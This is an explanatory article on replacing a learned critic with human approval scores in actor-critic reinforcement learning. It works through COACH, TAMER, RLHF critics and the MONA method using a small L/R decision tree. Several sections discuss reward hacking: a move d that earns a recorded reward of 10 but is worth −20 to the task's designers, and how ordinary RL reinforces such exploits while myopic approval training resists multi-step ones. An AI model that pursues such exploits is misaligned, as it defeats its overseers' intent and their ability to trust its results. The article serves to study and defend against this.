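# Overseer approval as a human-supplied value function in actor-critic learning

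## Rewards, value functions and actor-critic learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, usually based on an outcome, such as whether the agent won a game or its code passed a test. A human overseer can do part of this evaluation by scoring individual actions on how good they are likely to be in the long run, without waiting for the outcome. This score is called approval, and training makes actions with high approval more frequent.

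Many learning algorithms already keep running estimates, called value functions, of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, and use them to decide which actions to reinforce. A person's score of an action's long-run merit is much like such an estimate, and can replace it in the formulas with little other change. The two differ in where they come from and in whose future behaviour is taken as given. These differences only become clear from the definitions.

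### States, policies and values

At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of picking action $a$ in state $s$. If the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, which is the standard setting. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

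The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs seventeen. Episodes of known length don't need discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes every term but the first, so the agent maximises only its immediate reward. Such an agent is usually called myopic.

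Three quantities follow from the return. The state value is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

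$V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi$ might take, so the average advantage of a policy's own actions is always zero. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The superscript in $Q^\pi$ matters because an action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards. A chess sacrifice that wins by force in six moves has a high $Q$ for a player who will find all six moves, and a low one for a player who will miss the third. When people speak of the value of a move without naming a player, they often mean $Q^*$, the action value when the best possible policy is followed afterwards.

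### A two-step example

A small decision tree shows how these quantities differ. At the start the agent chooses L or R, and neither brings any reward. After L it chooses between a, with a reward of 4, and b, with a reward of 6. After R it chooses between c, with a reward of 2, and d, for which the training environment records a reward of 10. The episode then ends. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

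The overseer also has a way of acting in this tree, the policy $H$. Left to play alone, the overseer would go L and then a, and after R would choose c. The overseer is therefore no perfect player, since b beats a, and has never made anything of d. Computed from the recorded rewards, the values are these:

| State | $V^H$ | Action | $Q^H$ | $A^H$ | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | L | 4 | 0 | 6 |
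| Start | 4 | R | 2 | −2 | 10 |
| After L | 4 | a | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After L | 4 | b | 6 | +2 | 6 |
| After R | 2 | c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After R | 2 | d | 10 | +8 | 10 |

At the start, $Q^H$ is 4 for L and 2 for R, which are the values if the overseer takes over after the first move. $Q^*$ is 6 for L and 10 for R, which are the values if the best available move follows. Both columns are correct, even though they rank the opening moves in opposite order.

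Whether R is the better opening depends on what d is. It may be a good move, worth the full 10, that the overseer never thought of. Or it may exploit the way reward is recorded, so that the environment registers 10 although the result is worth −20 to the people who set the task. In that case, the true $Q^*$ of R drops to 2, because the best action after R is c, and the best plan in the tree is L followed by b. The $Q^H$ values of L and R are 4 and 2 in both cases, because $H$ never plays d.

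*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training with approval, gives a real example of a baffling strategy that turned out to be good. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and after the game understood to be brilliant. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so a high reward can only mean good play. Where the reward may be faulty, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery, or it could have led to situations where the reward no longer measures what its designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues think it unsafe to assume that people will be able to tell which has happened, or even that they will notice the question has come up.

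### How a critic learns from rewards

An actor-critic algorithm splits the learner into an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which picks the actions. The critic is an estimate of the value function, which turns raw rewards into an evaluation of each action that the actor can learn from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this arrangement to 1983 work by Barto and colleagues, in which a two-part system learned to balance a pole. In 2000 Konda and Tsitsiklis gave the first proof that such algorithms converge when the critic is only an approximation, provided the critic learns much faster than the actor and has a form compatible with the actor's.

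The reason for having a critic is noise. The simplest way to train a policy, an algorithm called REINFORCE, strengthens each action in proportion to the whole return that followed it. This is right on average, but in any one episode a fine move in a lost game takes the same punishment as the blunder that lost it. A critic makes it possible to judge a move by whether things look better after it than before. The measure of this is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

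$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate before the action, and $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is the revised estimate one step later, which includes one actual reward. The critic learns by moving its old estimate part of the way towards the new one, adding $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. This is called bootstrapping because the new estimate is partly based on another estimate.

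Suppose the agent in the tree follows $H$, the critic starts with an estimate of 0 for every state, and $\alpha$ is one half. In the first episode, L gives a TD error of 0 because the critic's estimate is 0 both before and after it. Move a then gives a reward of 4 where the critic's estimate was 0, so the error is 4 and the estimate for the state after L rises to 2. In the second episode, L gives an error of 2 because it now leads to a state with an estimate of 2, and the estimate for the start rises to 1. The reward for the second move now affects the TD error for the first. After a few more episodes, both estimates are close to 4, their true value under $H$.

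Once the critic has finished learning, with R tried often enough for it to learn the value 2 for the state after R, the agent can try moves that $H$ would not make. Playing b gives a TD error of 6 − 4 = +2, and playing R at the start gives 0 + 2 − 4 = −2. These are exactly the advantages in the table, because if the critic's $V$ is the true $V^\pi$, the average of $\delta_t$ for a given state and action is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes the TD error as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. With a half-trained critic the estimate is biased, because of bootstrapping. The actor then makes an action more probable if its TD error was positive and less probable if it was negative, a rule that comes from differentiating the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters.

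Eventually the agent will try R and then d. The TD error for d is 10 − 2 = +8, so the actor shifts strongly towards d, and the critic raises its estimate for the state after R from 2 to 6. The next time the agent plays R, the error at the start is 6 − 4 = +2, where before it was −2. One observed reward is enough to make the actor favour R more instead of less, and nobody had to understand why d gets a high reward. This is what one wants from reinforcement learning if d is a brilliant move, but if the 10 is a recording fault, the same updates reinforce R by mistake.

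Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual method for training language models with reinforcement learning, trains a critic alongside the policy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) explains that this critic learns by minimising its squared error against targets built from observed rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and judges each by its reward relative to the others'. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares the two methods over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally performed better when each update used little data. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that bootstrapped heavily and matched those that bootstrapped lightly, though it needed even larger batches on long tasks. These results suggest that a critic mainly improves efficiency.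 With or without a critic, the policy's training signal is derived from rewards that the environment recorded.

### Approval in place of observed outcomes

An overseer's score need not derive from any such reward. In December 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building agents around these scores and called them approval-directed agents. Each agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano meant this as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose whatever they predict will bring about some outcome. The drawback is that an action has to look good to both the agent and its overseer. In chess, for example, the agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

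In this proposal, the overseer should give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, and the size of the difference matters too. In Christiano's example, an agent believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows for certain whether it will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for staying put and −1,000 for a collapse, the expected rating of driving is about −9, so the agent stays where it is. To work properly under uncertainty, ratings therefore have to behave like expected returns, which already makes them similar to action values.

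Christiano's proposal concerns how an agent decides, which is separate from how it is trained. The relevant training method is myopic training. Richard Ngo, who doubts that the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, defined it in 2020 as training an agent to maximise the reward it receives in the next timestep, with a discount rate of 0. Earlier actions therefore get no credit for later rewards. For the agent to learn anything useful over many steps, the immediate reward must contain an estimate of what the action will lead to. Ngo writes this reward as an approval function $M(s,a)$ that depends only on the state and the action.

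Training optimises only one step ahead, while the overseer looks as far ahead as they can. In the tree, myopic training on the recorded rewards alone would give the agent no reason to prefer L or R, since both have a reward of 0. If an overseer also scores the actions by $Q^H$ with $\gamma = 1$, L gets 4 and R gets 2, so the agent learns to choose L. Farquhar and colleagues base their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), on this combination and test it on tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning goes wrong. Their agent maximises $r^I + r^A$ at each step, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects.

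Roboticists had by then already replaced the critic with a person. MacGlashan and colleagues start from the idea that human feedback resembles the advantage function, and they use it directly in the actor's update, without a learned critic. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended the method to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), where they explicitly describe the human trainer as the critic, who evaluates the actor's current policy.

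However, the overseer does not learn as a critic does. After one try of d, the trained critic raised its estimate for the state after R from 2 to 6, which made R attractive. An overseer who scores R at 2 will keep doing so until something changes their mind, no matter how often the environment records a 10 for d.

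## How approval takes the critic's place in the policy update

The rule for updating a policy contains one term that rates each action. In an actor-critic algorithm this term is the critic's estimate, but an overseer's score can replace it. Whether the replacement gives the same result depends on how the rule is derived.

### The policy gradient theorem

A policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, which in a neural network are its weights. Let $J(\theta)$ be the return the agent can expect from the start of an episode. To improve the policy in small steps, an algorithm needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a change of parameters raises $J$ fastest. Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that

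$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The factor $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)$ is the parameter change that makes action $a$ more probable in that state. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ scales this change.

The formula contains no derivatives of $d^\pi$ or $Q^\pi$, even though changing the policy changes which states the agent reaches and how much its later actions earn. The update therefore needs only one number per action to account for the future, and an overseer can supply that number without understanding the agent's parameters.

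An agent cannot add up every action in every state, so it uses the ones it happens to take. Actions the policy favours turn up more often, and dividing by $\pi(a|s)$ corrects for this. The gradient is then, up to a constant factor, the average of

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

over the states and actions that the policy produces.

### Why a baseline makes no difference on average

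Suppose someone subtracts a number $b(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$. This number, called a baseline, may differ between states but has to be the same for all actions in a state. Its contribution to the average update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so equal pushes on all actions cancel out. Subtracting the baseline $V^\pi(s)$ from $Q^\pi$ gives the advantage $A^\pi$, and $Q^\pi$ and $A^\pi$ therefore give the same expected update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that subtracting a baseline changes only the noise in the gradient estimate, not the agent's objective.

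A strict overseer who takes five points off every action and a lenient one who adds five will train the same policy on average, and this holds even if an overseer is strict in some states and lenient in others. Favouring certain actions, however, can change what the agent learns. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, note that a baseline that varies with the action can bias the update because it cannot be moved outside the sum over actions. For example, if an overseer gives two extra points to any move that comes with a confident explanation, the agent learns to explain itself confidently.

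### The COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues call their algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each action, it changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\, f_{t+1}\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $f_{t+1}$ is the trainer's score for the action just taken. If the score equals $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$ on average, for any function $v$ that ignores the action, then MacGlashan and colleagues can apply Sutton's theorem and conclude that training converges to a local optimum.

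Take the start of the L/R tree, and give the agent a single parameter $\theta$, so that it plays L with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it plays L and R equally often. Suppose that after the first move it plays as the overseer would, choosing a after L and c after R. L is then worth 4 and R is worth 2. The factor $\nabla_\theta\pi/\pi$ is +0.5 for L and −0.5 for R. With $\alpha = 0.2$, three different ways of scoring have these effects:

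| Scores used | Score for L | Score for R | Change in θ after L | Change in θ after R | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^\pi$ | 4 | 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| $A^\pi$ | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| $A^H$ | 0 | −2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The average update to $\theta$ is +0.1 with either kind of score, which raises the probability of L from 50% to about 52.5%. Differentiating the expected return, $2 + 2\pi(L)$, gives the same result, since its derivative at $\theta = 0$ is 0.5 and the step size is 0.2. With $Q^\pi$ scores, though, a single update can make L less likely. If the agent plays R, the probability of R rises to 55%, because its score of 2 is positive. The larger update after L outweighs this on average. With $A^\pi$ scores, the agent becomes more likely to play L whichever action it tries.

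### Late and infrequent scores

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, too fast for a person to score each one. Human feedback also typically lags the event by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so COACH assigns each score to the action taken $d$ steps earlier. If $d$ is wrong, praise for one action reinforces a nearby one. MacGlashan and colleagues set $d$ to 6 for the robot, or about 0.2 seconds. Arumugam and colleagues, whose agent acted much more slowly in the video game Minecraft, found that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked for their trainers.

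To let one score reach several actions, COACH keeps an eligibility trace $e$, a fading record of recent policy gradients:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}{\pi(a_{t-d}|s_{t-d})}$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_{t+1}\, e$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the record fades. At $\lambda = 0$, the score affects only one action. The robot's trainer could give +1, −1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller. For +1 and −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, which halves an action's credit in a little under half a second. For +4, $\lambda$ was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still gets about 70% as much credit as the latest one.

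The slow trace let the trainer reward a whole sequence of actions. In one exercise the trainer, one of the paper's authors, taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave it a +4 when it arrived. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. It learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. But a score spread over a few thousand actions is hardly a judgement of any one of them, and a +4 on arrival looks more like a reward for an outcome than approval of a step.

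### What the match requires

Human scores have exactly the same effect as a perfect critic's estimates only if they equal the current policy's $Q^\pi$ or $A^\pi$ on average, up to a baseline. The agent also has to follow that policy when it visits states and chooses actions. Because $Q^\pi$ depends on the agent's later actions, the overseer must be able to infer the policy from the agent's behaviour. Real training fails to meet each of these conditions to some extent, and the consequences differ by condition.

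Random errors in the scores only slow learning down, because they average out. Errors that depend on the action persist, so training improves the policy by the overseer's mistaken standard. Suppose the agent in the tree has learned to play d after R. R is now worth 10 under the agent's own policy, according to the recorded rewards, and the correct average step at $\theta = 0$ is −0.3, towards R. An overseer who still scores L at 4 and R at 2 produces a step of +0.1, towards L. This overseer has failed as a substitute for the critic, although that failure is desirable if the 10 was recorded in error.

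Coarse scores cause a milder problem. Arumugam and colleagues allow only −1, 0 and +1, which can convey the sign of an advantage but not its size. With two actions, the average update still moves the policy in the right direction, but with more than two, a slightly good action and an excellent one receive the same reinforcement.

The way the agent chooses actions can also break the match. Arumugam and colleagues make their agent always take its most probable action, although the theory calls for random sampling, because trainers find it hard to judge an agent that keeps varying its actions. The baseline then no longer cancels. An agent that slightly favours R would play R every time, and a $Q^\pi$ score of 2 would reinforce R indefinitely, since the agent would never try L and receive the 4. The overseer's $A^H$ score of −2 would make R less likely until the agent switched to L. The scale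 people use for scoring can therefore determine which action the agent learns, even though it makes no difference in theory.

Reusing old experience has a similar effect. Arumugam and colleagues store past actions with their scores and weight each action by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for changes in how the agent chooses actions, but not for states it has stopped visiting or for scores that compared an action with the agent's earlier behavior.

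Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, object that COACH leaves out the factor $\gamma^t$ inside $d^\pi$, so an update at step 10 counts as much as one at step 0. They give a five-state example in which going left earns more in total and going right earns more immediately. The best choice switches at a discount factor of about 0.6, but COACH, trained on one-step rewards, behaves as if there were no discounting. Their variant, E-COACH, restores the factor, and they prove that it converges. According to *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), most policy gradient methods also leave out this factor, which biases the gradient and brings training closer to maximising average reward.

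MacGlashan and colleagues concede that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact values. In practice the trainer guesses the policy from the agent's behaviour, as in their experiment, where people scored the same step differently after seeing different earlier behaviour. Some wrong guesses are harmless. An overseer who thinks the agent always opens with L, when it does so half the time, has the wrong $V^\pi$ for the start, but that value is only a baseline. The $A^H$ row of the table has exactly this error and still has the right average. A wrong guess about what the agent will do after R does bias the update, because it changes the score for R alone.

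### Learning a model of the scores

COACH uses each score once, to update the policy. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, instead trains a model to predict the scores, so that it can rate actions nobody has scored. It fits the model by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, interpret the model as an estimate of $Q$ for an ideal policy that the trainer has in mind. TAMER has no separate actor, so it is closer to value-learning methods such as Q-learning than to actor-critic learning.

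The same praise can make an action less likely in TAMER and more likely in COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train their robot to stay put when it saw the ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. Shown both, it correctly stayed. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the sum of the earlier rapid ones, so the model lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. In COACH, any positive score makes the action more probable. Neither interpretation of praise is right in general. Zhang and colleagues note that experiments with synthetic feedback found that convergence depends critically on whether the feedback is of the kind the algorithm assumes.

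### Reward models and PPO's critic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, also learns a model of human judgements, usually from comparisons. People see two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$ and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model $r$ so that the probability of picking $y_1$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

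Adding the same number to both scores leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons determine the scores for a prompt only up to a constant. By the policy gradient theorem, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt also leaves the policy gradient unchanged.

In single-response RLHF, the prompt can be treated as the state and the whole response as a single action. The episode ends with the response, so there are no later rewards and $Q(x,y)$ is simply $r(x,y)$. The reward model is then an action value, and the overseer doesn't have to guess the agent's later behaviour, because within the episode there is none. If raters consider how a conversation is likely to continue, their forecast is already part of the score. In this sense, single-response RLHF is myopic training on approval. In the original 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, people instead compared clips of simulated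 robots and games lasting a second or two, and the agent maximised the sum of the learned rewards over time.

PPO also has a critic, but it does a different job. PPO usually treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action, and the state is the prompt plus the response so far. The reward model's score arrives after the last token. The critic is a second network that estimates this final score from an unfinished response. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) explains that, in the common setting without discounting or bootstrapping, the critic's training target at every point in a response is the final reward. The reward model learns from people, but the critic learns from the reward model's scores for what the current policy writes, so it must change as the policy changes.

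Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.3 before a token and 0.6 after it, and the finished response scores 1. With full bootstrapping, the token's advantage is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Without bootstrapping, it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because the critic serves only as a baseline. In both cases, human judgement enters through the final score of 1.

GRPO has no critic. It uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the scores come from a model of human approval, this is close to COACH with whole responses as actions. Because each response's own score is included in the average, the expected update shrinks by one sixteenth for a group of 16, but keeps its direction. Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives some prompts more weight than others.

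### Critics in current training

After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO in 2025, open-source developers largely abandoned critics, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, because critics took up memory, complicated the code and gave unreliable estimates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that PPO's critic is commonly about as large as the policy. DeepSeek still used GRPO, which has no critic, for the specialist models that it merged into DeepSeek-V4. For tasks whose results are hard to verify, the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) describe a generative reward model, a language model that acts as the judge.

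Researchers have since returned to using critics for long tasks in which a model acts as an agent. GRPO waits for the slowest attempt in each group, which wastes time when some attempts take far longer than others. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, make one attempt per task and use a trained critic as the baseline, updating it twice for every policy update. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while an improved GRPO reached 27.0%. They report that the method was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. *T1* (2026) describes PPO training of an agent that works in a computer terminal. Its policy and critic have 122 billion parameters each and take turns on the same hardware. The critic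 trains for a full pass over a set of tasks before the first policy update.

The saving can be large when attempts take a lot of compute. In one comparison in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, PPO matched GRPO on terminal tasks with 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. PPO's critic had access to the grading tests and the target state, which were hidden from the agent. Using this information in the baseline does not bias the policy gradient estimate as long as, given the state, the information is independent of the agent's next action.

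*Unlocking the Critic* goes further and uses a critic as the reward. It first trains the critic with ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, then freezes it and trains a policy on the critic's estimates alone. Given one correct and one incorrect solution from an early version of the policy, the frozen critic rated the correct one higher 94% of the time. This reverses approval training, because a value estimate learned from already checked answers takes the place of the reward.

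## Which policy's future the overseer is judging

An overseer who judges an action's long-run merit has to assume something about who acts afterwards. They can assume that a perfect player takes over, that they take over themselves, or that the agent carries on. Scores based on these assumptions estimate $Q^*$, $Q^H$ and $Q^\pi$ respectively, where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy.

Under myopic training, this assumption determines what the agent learns. Suppose that the scores are exact and that training works perfectly, so the agent takes the highest-scoring action in every state. Let $\mu$ be the policy that the overseer assumes will take over. MONA's agent maximises immediate reward plus approval. If approval is the expected value of the next state under $\mu$, discounted by $\gamma$, the agent maximises $Q^\mu(s,a)$.

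A formula called the performance difference lemma then gives the agent's return compared with that of $\mu$:

$$V^\pi(s_0) - V^\mu(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The proof uses the fact that, on average, $A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$. Multiplying each of these terms by $\gamma^t$ and adding them over an episode cancels every value except $V^\mu(s_0)$, leaving the agent's return minus that value. On average, the agent therefore outperforms $\mu$ by the discounted sum of $A^\mu$ over its own actions.

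### If a perfect player took over

If $\mu$ is an optimal policy, the best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and no action has a positive advantage. If an agent always takes the highest-scoring action, the advantages of its actions sum to zero, so its return is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for MONA and call it an "existence proof" that the method can find an optimal policy for any task, given good enough approval.

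Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, describe the same fact in terms of planning. A learner given exact optimal values only needs to plan one step ahead, because the values already account for everything that follows. In the L/R tree, an overseer who computes $Q^*$ from the recorded rewards scores R at 10 and L at 6, and the agent plays R and then d. But the overseer can only give R a 10 if they already know about d, so an overseer who knows $Q^*$ for a hard task has in effect already solved it.

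### If the overseer took over

Overseers can more easily judge how well they would do themselves after the agent's action, which gives the scores $Q^H$. The average advantage of $H$'s own actions is zero, so the highest-scoring action in any state has an advantage of at least zero. By the lemma, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action does at least as well as the overseer from every state. This is Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem, which they prove using the textbook policy improvement theorem.

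In the tree, the agent picks L over R, by 4 to 2, and then b over a, by 6 to 4. Its return is 6, while the overseer's is 4. The advantages along this path are 0 and +2, which sum to 2, the difference between the two returns.

Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement, and perfect imitation of the overseer a zero-step improvement. "One-step" means that each action is judged as if the overseer took over immediately afterwards. The agent can still improve on the overseer at every step of a long episode, and the gains add up. But it has no reason to learn a sequence of moves that helps only if the agent makes all of them, such as R followed by d.

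*Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) gives a similar example and explains that judging actions by how a flawed reference policy would continue can produce a policy that isn't even locally optimal. A policy is locally optimal if changing any single decision never improves it. The agent trained in the L/R tree fails this test. It plays L and then b, but after R it would play d, because d has the highest score there. Changing only its first move to R would therefore raise its recorded return from 6 to 10.

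The agent could also reach d by accident. Suppose the reward for c were 5 instead of 2. The overseer would then score R at 5 and L at 4, for reasons unrelated to d, and the agent would play R. It would then choose d for its immediate reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot prove that myopic training rules out a given class of exploits. They argue that stumbling on an exploit is much less dangerous than optimising for one, because long exploits that look good but are actually bad are hard to find without planning.

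### Learning from an expert's values

Training on $Q^H$ predates MONA. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proposed an imitation learning algorithm that does this, called AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate). It uses costs instead of rewards, so it aims to minimise the expert's cost-to-go, the total cost from an action onwards if the expert takes over after it.

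In each round, the learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries some action there. The expert then takes control and finishes the episode, and the algorithm records the cost. It adds this example to those from all earlier rounds and trains a new policy to choose actions with a low expected cost-to-go. According to a footnote, the expert can also estimate the cost-to-go directly, and that estimate would count as approval in the sense used here.

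Using costs helps avoid the serious failures that can come from copying an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell describe a learner driving near a cliff. An algorithm that only counts disagreements with the expert might learn to drive over the edge, because from then on the expert simply goes straight and is easy to imitate. The expert's cost-to-go shows that this is a terrible move.

Let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. With enough data, and a learning algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, AggreVaTe guarantees in the limit of many rounds that

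$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(H) + T\epsilon_{\text{class}}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the best policy found. The term $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ measures how far the best policy the learner can represent falls short of always choosing the action with the lowest expert cost-to-go, averaged over the states seen in training. If the learner can represent good enough policies, it does about as well as the expert or better. The proof drops any improvement over the expert to keep the formula simple, so the bound doesn't show it.

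The $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ term can be large. In another of Ross and Bagnell's driving examples, a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert takes the short road without trouble, so the expert's values favour it, but no policy available to the learner can stay on it. The learner takes the short road and eventually falls off, even though it could have driven the long one safely. An overseer much more skilled than the agent may therefore give it bad advice by judging each action as if they would finish the job themselves. MONA's theorems avoid this problem by assuming the agent can take the highest-scoring action in every state.

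### If the agent carried on

An overseer could instead score each action by how well the agent itself would continue. The scores are then $Q^\pi$, and they have to change as the agent learns. Suppose that the overseer starts with $Q^H$, trains the agent fully, works out what the trained agent would do in each state, and scores all the actions again:

| Round | Who is assumed to continue | Score for L | Score for R | Agent's play after training | Recorded return |
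|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseer (a after L, c after R) | 4 | 2 | L, then b | 6 |
| 2 | Agent from round 1 (b after L, d after R) | 6 | 10 | R, then d | 10 |
| 3 | Agent from round 2 (b after L, d after R) | 6 | 10 | R, then d | 10 |

Training is myopic throughout, so the learning algorithm never credits an action for a later reward. The agent still ends up with the two-step plan that ordinary RL would find, because the overseer has passed the value of d back to R by updating the scores. A plan of five moves, each useless without the ones after it, can take five rounds, because each round passes the value back by one move.

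This procedure is policy iteration, a standard way to solve Markov decision processes. With $\mu$ as the agent's previous policy, the lemma shows that each new policy does at least as well as the previous one from every state. A problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvement must stop. When it does, no action has a positive advantage under the agent's own policy. By the lemma, no other policy can then have a higher return, so the final policy is optimal.

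A single round of policy improvement can be useful. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) starts from a simple policy that generates text by always picking the most probable next word. The improved policy tries each possible next word, uses the simple policy to finish the sequence, and keeps the word that led to the most probable full sequence.

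The agent can still switch to R even though real training changes a policy gradually and the overseer may not know exactly how the agent will continue. *PAST* (2026), a paper on training language models by self-distillation, proves that mixing a small enough share of a new policy into the current one raises expected reward, provided the new policy's actions have higher value on average under the current one. In the tree, if an agent whose policy is L and b starts opening with R a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, its recorded return rises from 6 to $6 + 4\epsilon$. The proof does not cover a gradient step in a neural network, which does not mix policies in this way.

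The overseer may be unsure how the agent will continue. Suppose the overseer assigns probability $p$ to the agent continuing in its own way and $1-p$ to it continuing as the overseer would. L is then worth $4 + 2p$ and R is worth $2 + 8p$, so R scores higher when $p$ exceeds one third. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* uses this kind of mixture to find improvements that following the reference policy alone would miss.

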